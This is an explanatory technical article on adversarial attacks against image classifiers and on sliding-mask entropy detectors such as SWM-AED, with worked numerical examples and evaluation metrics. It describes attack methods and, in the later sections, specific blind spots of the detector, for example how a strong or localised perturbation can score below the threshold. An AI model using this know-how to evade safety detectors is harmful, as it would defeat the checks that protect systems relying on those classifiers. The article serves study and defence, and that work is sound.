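# Detecting adversarial examples by masking parts of the input

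## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The best-known cases are photographs. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe an image network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. A person often sees no difference between the two versions. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since found it in speech recognition, text processing and malware detection.

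Defenders can try to make the classifier harder to fool, most often by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Or they can leave the classifier unchanged and screen its inputs. Masking detectors screen an input by hiding part of it, running the classifier again, and measuring how much the classifier's answer or confidence changes.

### What a classifier puts out

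An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can name. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, class $i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the confidence is about 94% and the margin is 3.

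Confidence depends on the scale of the logits as well as their order. Doubling all three logits in the example raises the confidence to 99.7% without changing the label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a network that looked robust because its logits were so large that a standard attack got almost no usable signal from it. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, exposed much of the weakness. A detector that uses confidence also depends on the scale of the logits, so a threshold tuned on one network may not suit another.

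### How small is a small change?

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a targeted adversarial example as an input $x'$ that is close to a valid input $x$ and that the classifier assigns to a wrong class of the attacker's choosing. In the untargeted version any wrong class will do. "Close" needs a ruler, and the literature mostly uses three:

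- $L_0$, the number of pixels that differ between the two images;
- $L_2$, the ordinary Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared changes and takes the root;
- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change too.

An attacker working under a size limit must keep the chosen distance below some bound, written $\epsilon$. Two changes that are nearly equal under one of the three distances can differ greatly under another. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same distance, 1.73, but the first change alters all 1,024 pixels slightly,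 while the second alters one pixel as much as possible. A mask that hides a small square can remove the second change completely but only a small part of the first. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

### The attacks that later results name

Most attack algorithms take one of two approaches. Some limit the size of the change to the input and make the classifier's error as large as they can within that limit, usually by raising the loss $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability $p_y$ of the true class $y$ shrinks. Others look for the smallest change that makes the predicted label wrong. Attacks of the second kind tend to end just across the boundary between two classes, while those of the first kind can end well inside the wrong class.

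These attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, raises the loss in a single step, moving every pixel value by the full allowance in whichever direction the gradient (the slope of the loss) indicates.
- FFGSM takes the same kind of step from a random starting point inside the limit. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used it as a cheap source of examples for adversarial training.
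- BIM, the basic iterative method, raises the loss in many small FGSM steps and clips the result back to the limit.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, has the same objective and limit as BIM and usually adds random starting points. The two are close enough that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, treat them as one attack.
- APGD, from Croce and Hein, is PGD that sets its own step size, halving it when the loss stops climbing.
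- PIFGSM++ lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, with the aim of fooling networks that the attacker cannot inspect. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks*, spread its noise over neighbourhoods of pixels, but the noise still covers the whole image faintly, so this is not a patch attack in the sense below.

Three more look for a small Euclidean distance:

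- DeepFool seeks the shortest path to the nearest class boundary, treating the network at each step as if it were linear.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus a penalty that keeps falling until the target class's logit leads its closest rival by a set amount, $\kappa$. This is its confidence setting: at $\kappa = 0$ the wrong class need only win, and at larger values it must win clearly.
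- The Boundary Attack, from Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and shrinks its distance to the original while keeping the label wrong.

The last group changes few pixels, with little or no limit on how much each one changes:

- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, picks pixels greedily for how much they raise the target class and lower the others.
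- OnePixel maximises the probability of a wrong class by recolouring one pixel, or a handful. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that a single pixel was enough for 23% to 35% of original CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the network.
- Pixle lowers the true class's probability by copying some of the image's own pixels to new positions. Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), in *Pixle*, fooled one CIFAR-10 network on every image they tried, changing about 27 pixels on average.

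In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one region of the image in any way, so the change need not be subtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a sticker to raise the probability of a chosen class on average over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that one design would work almost anywhere. In their demonstration, a network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

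The attacks also need different amounts of access. Gradient-based attacks, from FGSM to JSMA, require access to the internals of a network, either the target or a substitute. OnePixel and Pixle need only the class probabilities, and the Boundary Attack needs only the final label. An attack with less access can still keep its changes to the image small. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on a common network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. The Boundary Attack's median squared distance from the original image was only about a third larger than DeepFool's, and a tenth of FGSM's.

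A fixed attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the detector to search for an input that fools both. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist for testing defences, which includes using adaptive attacks, trying a varied set of attacks and checking that each has run to convergence.

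### Detectors and their scores

A detector computes a score from the input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. The score is chosen so that adversarial examples tend to get higher values than clean images. For example, the sliding-mask detector in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an average uncertainty over masked copies of the input.

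Rejecting an adversarial image is less useful than classifying it correctly. A car that rejects a doctored stop sign still has no correct reading of the sign and needs a fallback, such as slowing down. The detector can also reject a clean image that the classifier labeled correctly. For both reasons, a detector's success rate is not directly comparable with the accuracy of a hardened classifier, which has to produce the correct label under attack.

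Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 adversarial and 100 clean images. The counts below fit the percentages that Li and colleagues report for one of their best cases, JSMA with a mask of 7 by 7 pixels.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Clean | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. If it flags 97 of 100, the rate is 97%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, which is 5% if it flags 5 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, here 97 of 102, or 95.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images not flagged, here (97% + 95%) / 2 = 96%. This equals plain accuracy, 192 correct decisions out of 200, because the two groups are the same size.

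On a test with 100 adversarial images and 100 clean ones, an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. A detector that flags every image gets all the adversarial images right and all the clean ones wrong, while one that flags nothing does the reverse, so both score 50%. A detector that flags 70% of images at random also scores 50% on average, because it is right about 70 adversarial images and 30 clean ones. An accuracy of 60% is therefore only ten points above chance. Flagging every image also gives a detection rate of 100%, so a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

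Precision can also be misleading, because it depends on the proportion of inputs that are adversarial. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector from the table catches 97 of the 100 adversarial images in a set of 100,000, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Its precision falls from 95% to about 2%, although the detector has not changed. Plain accuracy is useless here too, because a detector that flags nothing would score 99.9%. The detection rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy do not depend on the proportion of adversarial inputs.

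These numbers are all measured at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. To evaluate the detector's score independently of the threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

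A detector can have a high AUC and still be weak in practice, because the average includes thresholds nobody would use. Yang and colleagues therefore also report detection rates at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In one of their comparisons, a detector based on the geometry of a network's hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.990 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. It caught 98% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 55% at 1%. The 1% result matters most for a system that handles a large stream of mostly clean images.

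### Covering part of a picture

Hiding part of an image and observing how a classifier responds predates masking detectors. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image network locates the object it names or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map in which sharp drops mark the regions the network relied on.

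In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. The label did not change for most other positions of the square. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

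*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classes this technique, known as occlusion, among the input modification methods, which treat the network as a black box. Occlusion needs no gradients or retraining, only the ability to submit an altered picture and read the output. The filling can also vary. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixel values. Zeiler and Fergus used their maps to find which parts of an ordinary photograph contain the evidence for a label. A masking detector takes much the same measurements from a photograph of unknown origin and reduces them to a single score.

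## Why a perturbed image may react more strongly to a mask

A masking detector can work only if an adversarial image reacts to a mask differently from a clean one. Researchers have attributed this difference to the small margin many attacks leave, the way perturbed pixels depend on one another, and the concentration of some perturbations in one spot. These explanations overlap, but they differ on which attacks a mask should expose.

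The small margin is the most common explanation. An attack that minimises its change, such as DeepFool, leaves the image next to a decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where two classes tie, and a slight further change may push it back across. Li, Xu and colleagues give this as the reason to expect their sliding-mask detector to work. Yang and colleagues, who hide one pixel at a time, likewise conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, make the argument formal. If $C(x)$ is the label of image $x$, a minimal attack solves

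$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C(x).$$

Shrinking the solution $\delta^*$ by even a tiny fraction must restore the original label, because otherwise the shrunken version would be a smaller successful attack.

In *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, Zuo and Zeng (2020) reason that an attack's optimiser adjusts the pixels over many rounds, so the pixels act on the classifier "altogether", and removing some of them may ruin the effect of the rest. This can distinguish perturbed images from clean ones only if the same loss affects clean images less. To make that more likely, Zuo and Zeng fill in the erased pixels from their surroundings before running the classifier again.

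How concentrated the perturbation is matters mainly for patch attacks, which confine it to one small region. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) present a detector called TaintRadar in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*. It relies on the idea that covering this region should make the predicted label fall much further in the classifier's ranking than covering an equally small region of a clean image.

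### A worked example with two classes

Take a two-class classifier whose logits are linear in the pixels, and divide the image into 16 regions. Let $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the wrong one. Because the classifier is linear, each region adds its own amount to $m$, whatever the other regions contain. Suppose each region of the clean image adds 0.25, so that $m = 4$. The true class then has probability

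$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = 98.2\%.$$

The prediction entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes split it equally. For the clean image it is 0.13 bits. If the filling favours neither class, hiding a region sets its contribution to zero, so one mask lowers the clean margin to 3.75 and raises the entropy to 0.16 bits.

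Now let an attacker subtract 5 or 12 from $m$, either in equal parts across the image or all in one region.

| Image | Before masking | Entropy (bits) | One region hidden | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | true class leads by 4 | 0.13 | true class leads by 3.75 | 0.16 |
| Perturbation of 5, spread evenly | wrong class leads by 1 | 0.84 | wrong class leads by 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Perturbation of 5 in one region, mask on it | wrong class leads by 1 | 0.84 | true class leads by 3.75 | 0.16 |
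| Perturbation of 5 in one region, mask elsewhere | wrong class leads by 1 | 0.84 | wrong class leads by 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Perturbation of 12, spread evenly | wrong class leads by 8 | 0.004 | wrong class leads by 7.5 | 0.007 |

When the perturbation of 5 covers the image evenly, the masked adversarial image has more than five times the entropy of the masked clean one. But the gap between the two images is almost the same without the mask, at 0.71 bits before masking and 0.70 bits after. The small margin, which a detector could have measured from the original output, accounts for nearly all of the gap.

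The mask helps a little more if the detector measures the drop in confidence. The adversarial image loses 1.2 percentage points and the clean image 0.5, even though the mask moves the adversarial margin only a quarter as far. This happens because the softmax curve is steeper near the decision boundary. For each unit of margin, the probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)$, which is 0.20 at a margin of 1 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the same small change in margin affects confidence about eleven times as much at the smaller margin.

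If the whole perturbation is instead in one region, a mask over that region removes it completely, and the true class leads by 3.75, as in the masked clean image. At the other 15 positions, the mask removes only evidence for the true class, so the wrong class's lead grows. The entropy averaged over all 16 positions is 0.73 bits, lower than before masking. An average can therefore hide the attack, even though the label changes at one position. The label also changes under a stronger attack, with a perturbation of 12 in the region instead of 5. The wrong class then leads by 8 before masking, but covering the region still gives the true class a lead of 3.75.

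Spreading the perturbation of 12 evenly reverses the sign of the difference. The perturbed image's masked entropy is then less than a twentieth of the clean image's, so a detector that flags high entropy would flag the clean image first.

This example has no joint effect, because a linear classifier adds up the regions' contributions. Hiding four regions of the evenly spread perturbation of 5 removes a quarter of the perturbation and a quarter of the evidence for the true class, so the wrong class still leads by 0.75. But if a defender could restore the original content of those four regions, each region's contribution would go from −0.0625 back to 0.25, and the true class would lead by 0.25. Erasing and restoring can therefore undo an attack without any special dependence among the perturbed pixels. Real networks aren't linear and may well have such dependence, but a label that changes after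 restoration doesn't prove it.

The point at which a real attack stops determines which row of the table it resembles. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops at the lead set by $\kappa$, but PGD can continue past a lead of 1. Li, Xu and colleagues indeed find that the masked entropies of BIM, PGD, APGD and PIFGSM++ examples look much like those of clean images. For adversarial images that score low, they suggest that the attack has removed essential features of the original and added features of the new class. The perturbation of 12 is the linear equivalent of this change.

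### Attacking the image again

If adversarial images lie next to a decision boundary, a second attack should need only a small perturbation to change the label again. Morimoto and colleagues based a correction method on this idea. Without knowing the original image or its label, they take an image that a detector has flagged and push it in the direction that lowers the score of its current label, until the label changes. If the classifier were linear and had two classes, this direction would be exactly opposite to that of the first attack.

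The experiments covered seven attacks on three datasets, with 1,000 adversarial images for each combination. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.157. A DeepFool re-attack restored the original label with a move of about 0.0003, roughly one five-hundredth as far. For FGSM, the two distances were 1.139 and 0.0032. Across all the datasets and attacks, re-attacking restored the original label for at least 91% of images.

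A second attack can restore an image's original label without reversing the first attack's changes. LocalSearch, an attack that greedily perturbs a few pixels at a time using only the class probabilities, made much larger changes, averaging 5.756 on CIFAR-10. Re-attacking these images with DeepFool moved them almost at right angles to the direction of the originals (cosine similarity 0.008), yet restored 91% of the labels with an average move of 0.019. The images were close to a decision boundary even though they were far from the originals.

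Masking doesn't follow a gradient, so random noise is a more relevant comparison. Morimoto and colleagues made 25 noisy copies of each adversarial image and took the majority label. If the nearby boundary were flat, random noise would move at most about half the copies across it. With noise of length 1, the vote recovered the original label for 82% of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 and 99% of BIM examples on ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues infer that the wrong-class region around such an image bulges into the region of the true class, so that most directions lead out of it. This is the best support in their results for expecting a mask to work, because it suggests that an unguided change can be enough to restore the original label.

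But recovery depends on the length of the noise. On the same CIFAR-10 examples, noise of length 0.01 recovered only 14% of labels, and noise of length 10 only 15%. Weak noise recovers few labels partly because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random direction among that many typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the line to the boundary. Strong noise pushes the copies into other classes. Noise of every length tried worked poorly on LocalSearch examples, recovering at most 17% of labels on CIFAR-10.

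The design of the experiments also favours the small-margin explanation. Morimoto and colleagues describe the size of each first attack as the amount needed to change the label, and the tiny re-attacks are consistent with this, even for FGSM and BIM. In other experiments, these two attacks often use the full perturbation allowed and push the image well inside the wrong class. The targeted attacks give some idea of what happens in that case. When FGSM aimed for the classifier's second choice on CIFAR-10, an FGSM re-attack restored 96% of labels. When it aimed for the fifth choice, the average perturbation grew from 1.06 to 9.18 and the recovery rate fell to 12%. A re-attack can also fail by pushing the image into a third class, as in examples that Morimoto and colleagues plotted, so a failure doesn't show that the image was stable.

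Some clean images are fragile too. An earlier detector, Attack as Defense, flags images whose labels change after a re-attack that takes unusually little effort. In Morimoto and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with BIM as the re-attack, it caught 99.6% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 81.2% of FGSM examples, but it also flagged 13.4% of clean images. A masking detector that relies on small margins is likely to have trouble with the same clean images.

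### Detecting a small margin without a mask

The worked example implies that a detector could find low-margin attacks without hiding anything. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, come close to testing this. They define an image's input sensitivity as the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, with the classifier's own predicted label $\hat{y}$ standing in for the true one:

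$$S(x,\hat{y}) = \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x,\hat{y})}{\partial x} \right\|_2 .$$

For the two-class linear classifier, this is $(1-p)$ times a constant, where $p$ is now the probability of the predicted class. The factor is 0.018 for the clean image, 0.27 when the wrong class leads by 1, and 0.0003 when it leads by 8. Li, Wang and Wu derive the same tendency for sensitivity to grow as the margin shrinks in a network with many classes. It is only a tendency because the gradient also depends on how steeply the logits change with the pixels, which varies from image to image in a real network.

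They trained a small network to separate clean from adversarial images using only these gradients. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 against DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, another attack that minimises Euclidean distance. The AUC fell to 0.86 against untargeted PGD and 0.64 against targeted PGD. According to Li, Wang and Wu, it fell because attacks that limit only the largest pixel change usually end far from the boundary, where sensitivity is about the same as for normal images. The worked example has the same pattern, although this detector used no mask.

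A defender might try to catch both deviations, images too close to the boundary and images too far from it. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, point out that clean images withstand random noise but change label after only a few well-chosen gradient steps. They hypothesise that most perturbed images lack at least one of these properties. In the worked example, the clean image is 4 away from a tie, while the weaker spread-out attack leaves the image 1 away and the stronger one leaves it 8 away, so a test of both properties could catch either attack. But when Li, Wang and Wu ran this detector on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.90 against the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack and only 0.52 against untargeted PGD, hardly better than chance.

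### Hiding the pixels that carry the attack

Li, Wang and Wu also tried removing the perturbation itself. They ranked the pixels of each adversarial image by their influence on the detector and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing the top 5% lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 63.7%, but zeroing the top 10% lowered it only to between 78% and 79%. They attributed the higher rate at 10% to the loss of information the classifier needs.

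These results only modestly support the joint-effect explanation. Blanking the most suspicious pixels undid the attack in about a third of cases, so many of the perturbations may have kept working without those pixels. But the success rate counts any wrong label, and scattered black pixels can also cause errors. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a perturbation that still worked after the blanking from a new error that the blanking caused.

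The evidence is clearer for patch attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues took 200 images carrying an adversarial patch, removed the most important pixels 100 at a time, and recorded where the original label stood in the classifier's ranking. The label fell faster than it did for clean images. But covering the most important region and checking the label's rank was a poor way to detect patches, because in a clean photograph that region may contain most of the main object, and covering it also sends the label far down the ranking.

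TaintRadar therefore narrows the region before covering it:

1. It uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer to estimate which region supports the predicted label, and covers that region.
2. It notes which other labels gain most, since these are the labels that the region was holding down.
3. For each of them, it finds the part of the image that suppresses it.
4. It covers only the area where all those parts overlap, and measures how far the original label falls.

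A patch has to suppress many labels from one small area, so on an attacked image the parts that most affect those labels overlap. On a clean image these parts tend to be scattered, for instance over a cat's ear and tail, so their overlap leaves little to mask. In scene classification, TaintRadar detected more than 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 6%. This supports the explanation that an attack's influence is concentrated in a small area, but the result depends on finding the right place to mask. Trying a mask at every position avoids this search, but the mask will miss the patch at most positions.

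### A masked image is itself unusual

Besides removing information, which is the effect all these explanations rely on, a mask adds a black or grey square that the classifier may never have seen in training. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects ordinary images. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The predicted labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With half of each image blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of the masks. For example, it labelled a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which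 patches were missing.

Suppose the filling in the worked example favours the wrong class by 1 instead of being neutral. The masked clean image now has a margin of 2.75 and an entropy of 0.33 bits, twice its earlier entropy. In the image with the evenly spread perturbation of 5, the wrong class's lead grows to 1.94 and the entropy falls to 0.55 bits. The entropy gap between the two images shrinks from 0.70 bits to 0.22, although neither the attack nor the position of the mask has changed. A filling that favoured the true class would widen the gap. The defender can compensate for some of this effect by setting the detector's threshold on masked clean images, but only for one network and one filling.

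How much the problem affects a detector depends on its masks. Jain and colleagues removed many patches at once, which makes an image more unusual than covering one small square does. In Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion maps, a single grey square did not change the label at most positions. Scattered masks do more harm. When Zuo and Zeng erased a random 5% of pixels without filling them in, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 100% to about 36%.

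Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the bias. The first is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, called tokens, so a defender can drop the tokens under the mask instead of filling them in. Their transformer mostly kept its original label even after losing large parts of the image, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. The second is to retrain a convolutional network on images with half their patches blacked out at random, which made ResNet-50's predictions far more stable under masking. But a defender who retrains the classifier for a masking detector loses the practical advantage of leaving it unchanged.

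## How the sliding-window entropy score is computed

SWM-AED, the sliding-window detector that Li and colleagues released in November 2025, leaves the classifier as it is and covers part of the input with a dark square. Its score is the Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy (SMCE), the classifier's prediction entropy averaged over every position of the square. The steps are:

1. Put a square mask, $s$ pixels on a side, in the top left corner of the image and set the pixels under it to zero.
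2. Run the classifier on this masked copy and record the probability of each class.
3. Compute the prediction entropy of those probabilities.
4. Move the mask along, left to right and then top to bottom, and repeat steps 2 and 3 at each position.
5. Average the entropies.
6. Flag the image if the average is above a threshold, by default 0.1 bits.

With $n$ mask positions and $K$ classes, and with $p_{ik}$ as the probability of class $k$ when the mask is at position $i$, the score of image $x$ is

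$$\mathrm{SMCE}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log_2 p_{ik}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the entropy of a single masked copy. Li and colleagues use $m$ for both the side length of the mask and the number of classes, so their pseudocode, read literally, would sum over only seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes when the mask is 7 pixels wide. This is surely a notation error, since their main formula sums over all classes.

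Setting pixels to zero makes them black if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But many image networks first subtract the average colour of the training set, after which zero represents that average colour. The paper describes the square as dark but doesn't specify whether masking happens before or after this subtraction. The order could matter because the fill colour can itself bias the network toward one class.

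### The range of the score and the threshold

The score approaches 0 when the classifier is almost certain of some class in every masked copy. Its maximum is $\log_2 K$, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. Li and colleagues prove this by maximising the entropy at one position while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that requirement, the condition for a maximum is

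$$-\log_2 p_k - \frac{1}{\ln 2} + \lambda = 0.$$

The condition is the same for every class, so all the probabilities must equal $1/K$, which gives an entropy of $\log_2 K$. This is the largest possible entropy, so an average of entropies over the same $K$ classes can't exceed it.

The default threshold of 0.1 is 3% of the way up this range. Suppose a ten-class classifier is equally confident on every masked copy. The score reaches 0.1 when confidence falls to 98.7% if all the remaining probability goes to one other class, or to 99.1% if it is spread evenly over the other nine. The default therefore flags images on which the classifier is typically less than about 99% confident under the mask. The clean image in the two-class example above had a masked entropy of 0.16 bits, so it would be a false alarm.

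Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 gave an accuracy above 75% on most attacks with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Other networks may need a different threshold. They point out that a less accurate classifier is less confident on clean images, which raises their entropy and makes clean and adversarial scores overlap more.

### A small example

This example uses a 4-by-4-pixel picture of a cat and a 2-by-2-pixel mask that moves two pixels at a time, so the mask has four positions. The classifier has three classes: cat, dog and ship. An attacker has altered a copy of the picture so that the classifier labels it a dog. The probabilities below are invented.

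| Mask position | Clean: cat / dog / ship | Entropy (bits) | Adversarial: cat / dog / ship | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 99% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.09 | 20% / 70% / 10% | 1.16 |
| Top right | 99.8% / 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.02 | 5% / 90% / 5% | 0.57 |
| Bottom left | 97% / 2% / 1% | 0.22 | 50% / 45% / 5% | 1.23 |
| Bottom right | 99.8% / 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.02 | 1% / 98% / 1% | 0.16 |
| Average (SMCE) | | 0.09 | | 0.78 |

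For the adversarial picture with its top left corner covered, the entropy is

$$-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.46 + 0.36 + 0.33 \approx 1.16.$$

At a threshold of 0.1, the detector flags the adversarial picture and narrowly passes the clean one. One window position on the clean picture has a value well above 0.1, but the other three bring the average below the threshold.

At the bottom left, the mask restores the adversarial picture's original label, cat. The change of label doesn't itself affect the score, because entropy depends on how the probability is spread, not on which class gets which share. If the classifier had given 50% to dog and 45% to cat, the label would have stayed dog and the entropy would still have been 1.23 bits.

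### The entropy map

Li and colleagues also plot the entropies, before averaging them, in a Mask Entropy Field Map. The map colours each mask position by the entropy of the corresponding masked copy, with red and black for high values and yellow and white for low ones. It resembles the occlusion maps of Zeiler and Fergus, which plot the probability of the correct class, but a defender can draw an entropy map without knowing that class.

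Li and colleagues drew maps for randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and for FGSM versions of the same images. The adversarial maps were consistently darker. The maps of some clean images also had dark areas, which the researchers attributed to the classifier not having learned those images well.

SMCE is the average entropy across all mask positions, so it discards the spatial pattern. A map of 16 positions with 3.2 bits at one position and zero at the rest has the same average, 0.2 bits, as a map with 0.2 bits at every position. The first map would suggest that one region controls the classifier's answer, as in a patch attack. The second would suggest that the classifier is slightly unsure of the image wherever the mask is.

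Averaging weakens local signals most when there are many mask positions. Suppose a 7 by 7 mask moves one pixel at a time over a CIFAR-10 image that contains a 5 by 5 pixel patch away from the edges. The mask covers the whole patch at only 9 of its 676 positions. Even if the entropy rose to its maximum of 3.32 bits at all nine, they would add only 0.04 bits to the average, less than half the default threshold.

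### How many times the classifier runs

For a square image with sides of $N$ pixels and a mask that moves $t$ pixels at a time (the stride), the number of positions is

$$n = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{N-s}{t} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image with a stride of 1, a 7-pixel mask has 26 positions in each direction, so the detector runs the classifier 676 times. A 3-pixel mask needs 900 runs and a 9-pixel mask 576. Screening the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the 7-pixel mask would take 6.76 million runs. A graphics processor can handle many masked copies at once, but the total computation is still 676 times that of ordinary classification. The cost also grows with the size of the image. For a 224-pixel photograph, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a mask enlarged in proportion to 49 pixels has 30,976 positions.

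The paper doesn't give the stride. Its illustration of the 7-pixel mask shows 16 masked copies of each image, which would fit a stride of 7 or 8, although these may be only a selection. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to look for the stride in the code Li and colleagues put on GitHub.

The stride also determines which pixels the mask covers. Sixteen squares of 7 by 7 pixels cover at most 784 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so at a stride of 7 or 8 the mask misses nearly a quarter of the image. An attack that alters one pixel there would remain intact in every masked copy. At a stride of 1 the mask covers every pixel, but it covers a pixel near the centre at 49 positions and a corner pixel at only one. Wherever the altered pixel is, at least about 93% of the masked copies still contain it.

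### Level and variation

SMCE averages the level of uncertainty across masked copies of the image. Its formula computes the entropy of each copy separately, without comparing the copies with one another or with the unmasked image. Li and colleagues introduce SMCE in their abstract as a way "to quantify model confidence fluctuation under occlusion", and they later add that it measures how often the predicted class changes, but the formula does neither directly.

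A classifier that splits its probability equally between two classes at every mask position scores 1 bit, even though the mask has no effect. A classifier that is certain the image is a dog under half the masks and certain it is a cat under the other half scores 0, even though its label changes with the mask. Li and colleagues associate high scores with large changes in confidence and label, but the maximum score, $\log_2 K$, requires the same uniform output at every position.

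In practice, level and variation often go together. When a mask pushes an image across a decision boundary, neighbouring masks may well leave it close to the boundary, where entropy is high. But a strong local attack, such as the perturbation of 12 confined to one region in the two-class example above, can produce variation without a high level. One mask restores the true label, but the classifier is confident both before and after, so the SMCE is about 0.01 bits, far below the threshold and below the clean image's 0.16.

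A standard identity separates the two quantities. Let $p_i$ be the list of class probabilities at position $i$, let $\bar p$ be the average of these lists over all positions, and let $H$ be the entropy. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first term on the right is SMCE. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each masked prediction is from the average prediction and is zero only if they all agree. It equals the mutual information between the mask position and the predicted class. For the adversarial version of the cat picture, the total of 0.98 bits consists of 0.78 bits of SMCE and 0.20 bits of divergence. For the clean version, the two terms are 0.090 and 0.008 bits. For the classifier that alternates between being certain of "dog" and certain of "cat", the divergence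 is 1 bit.

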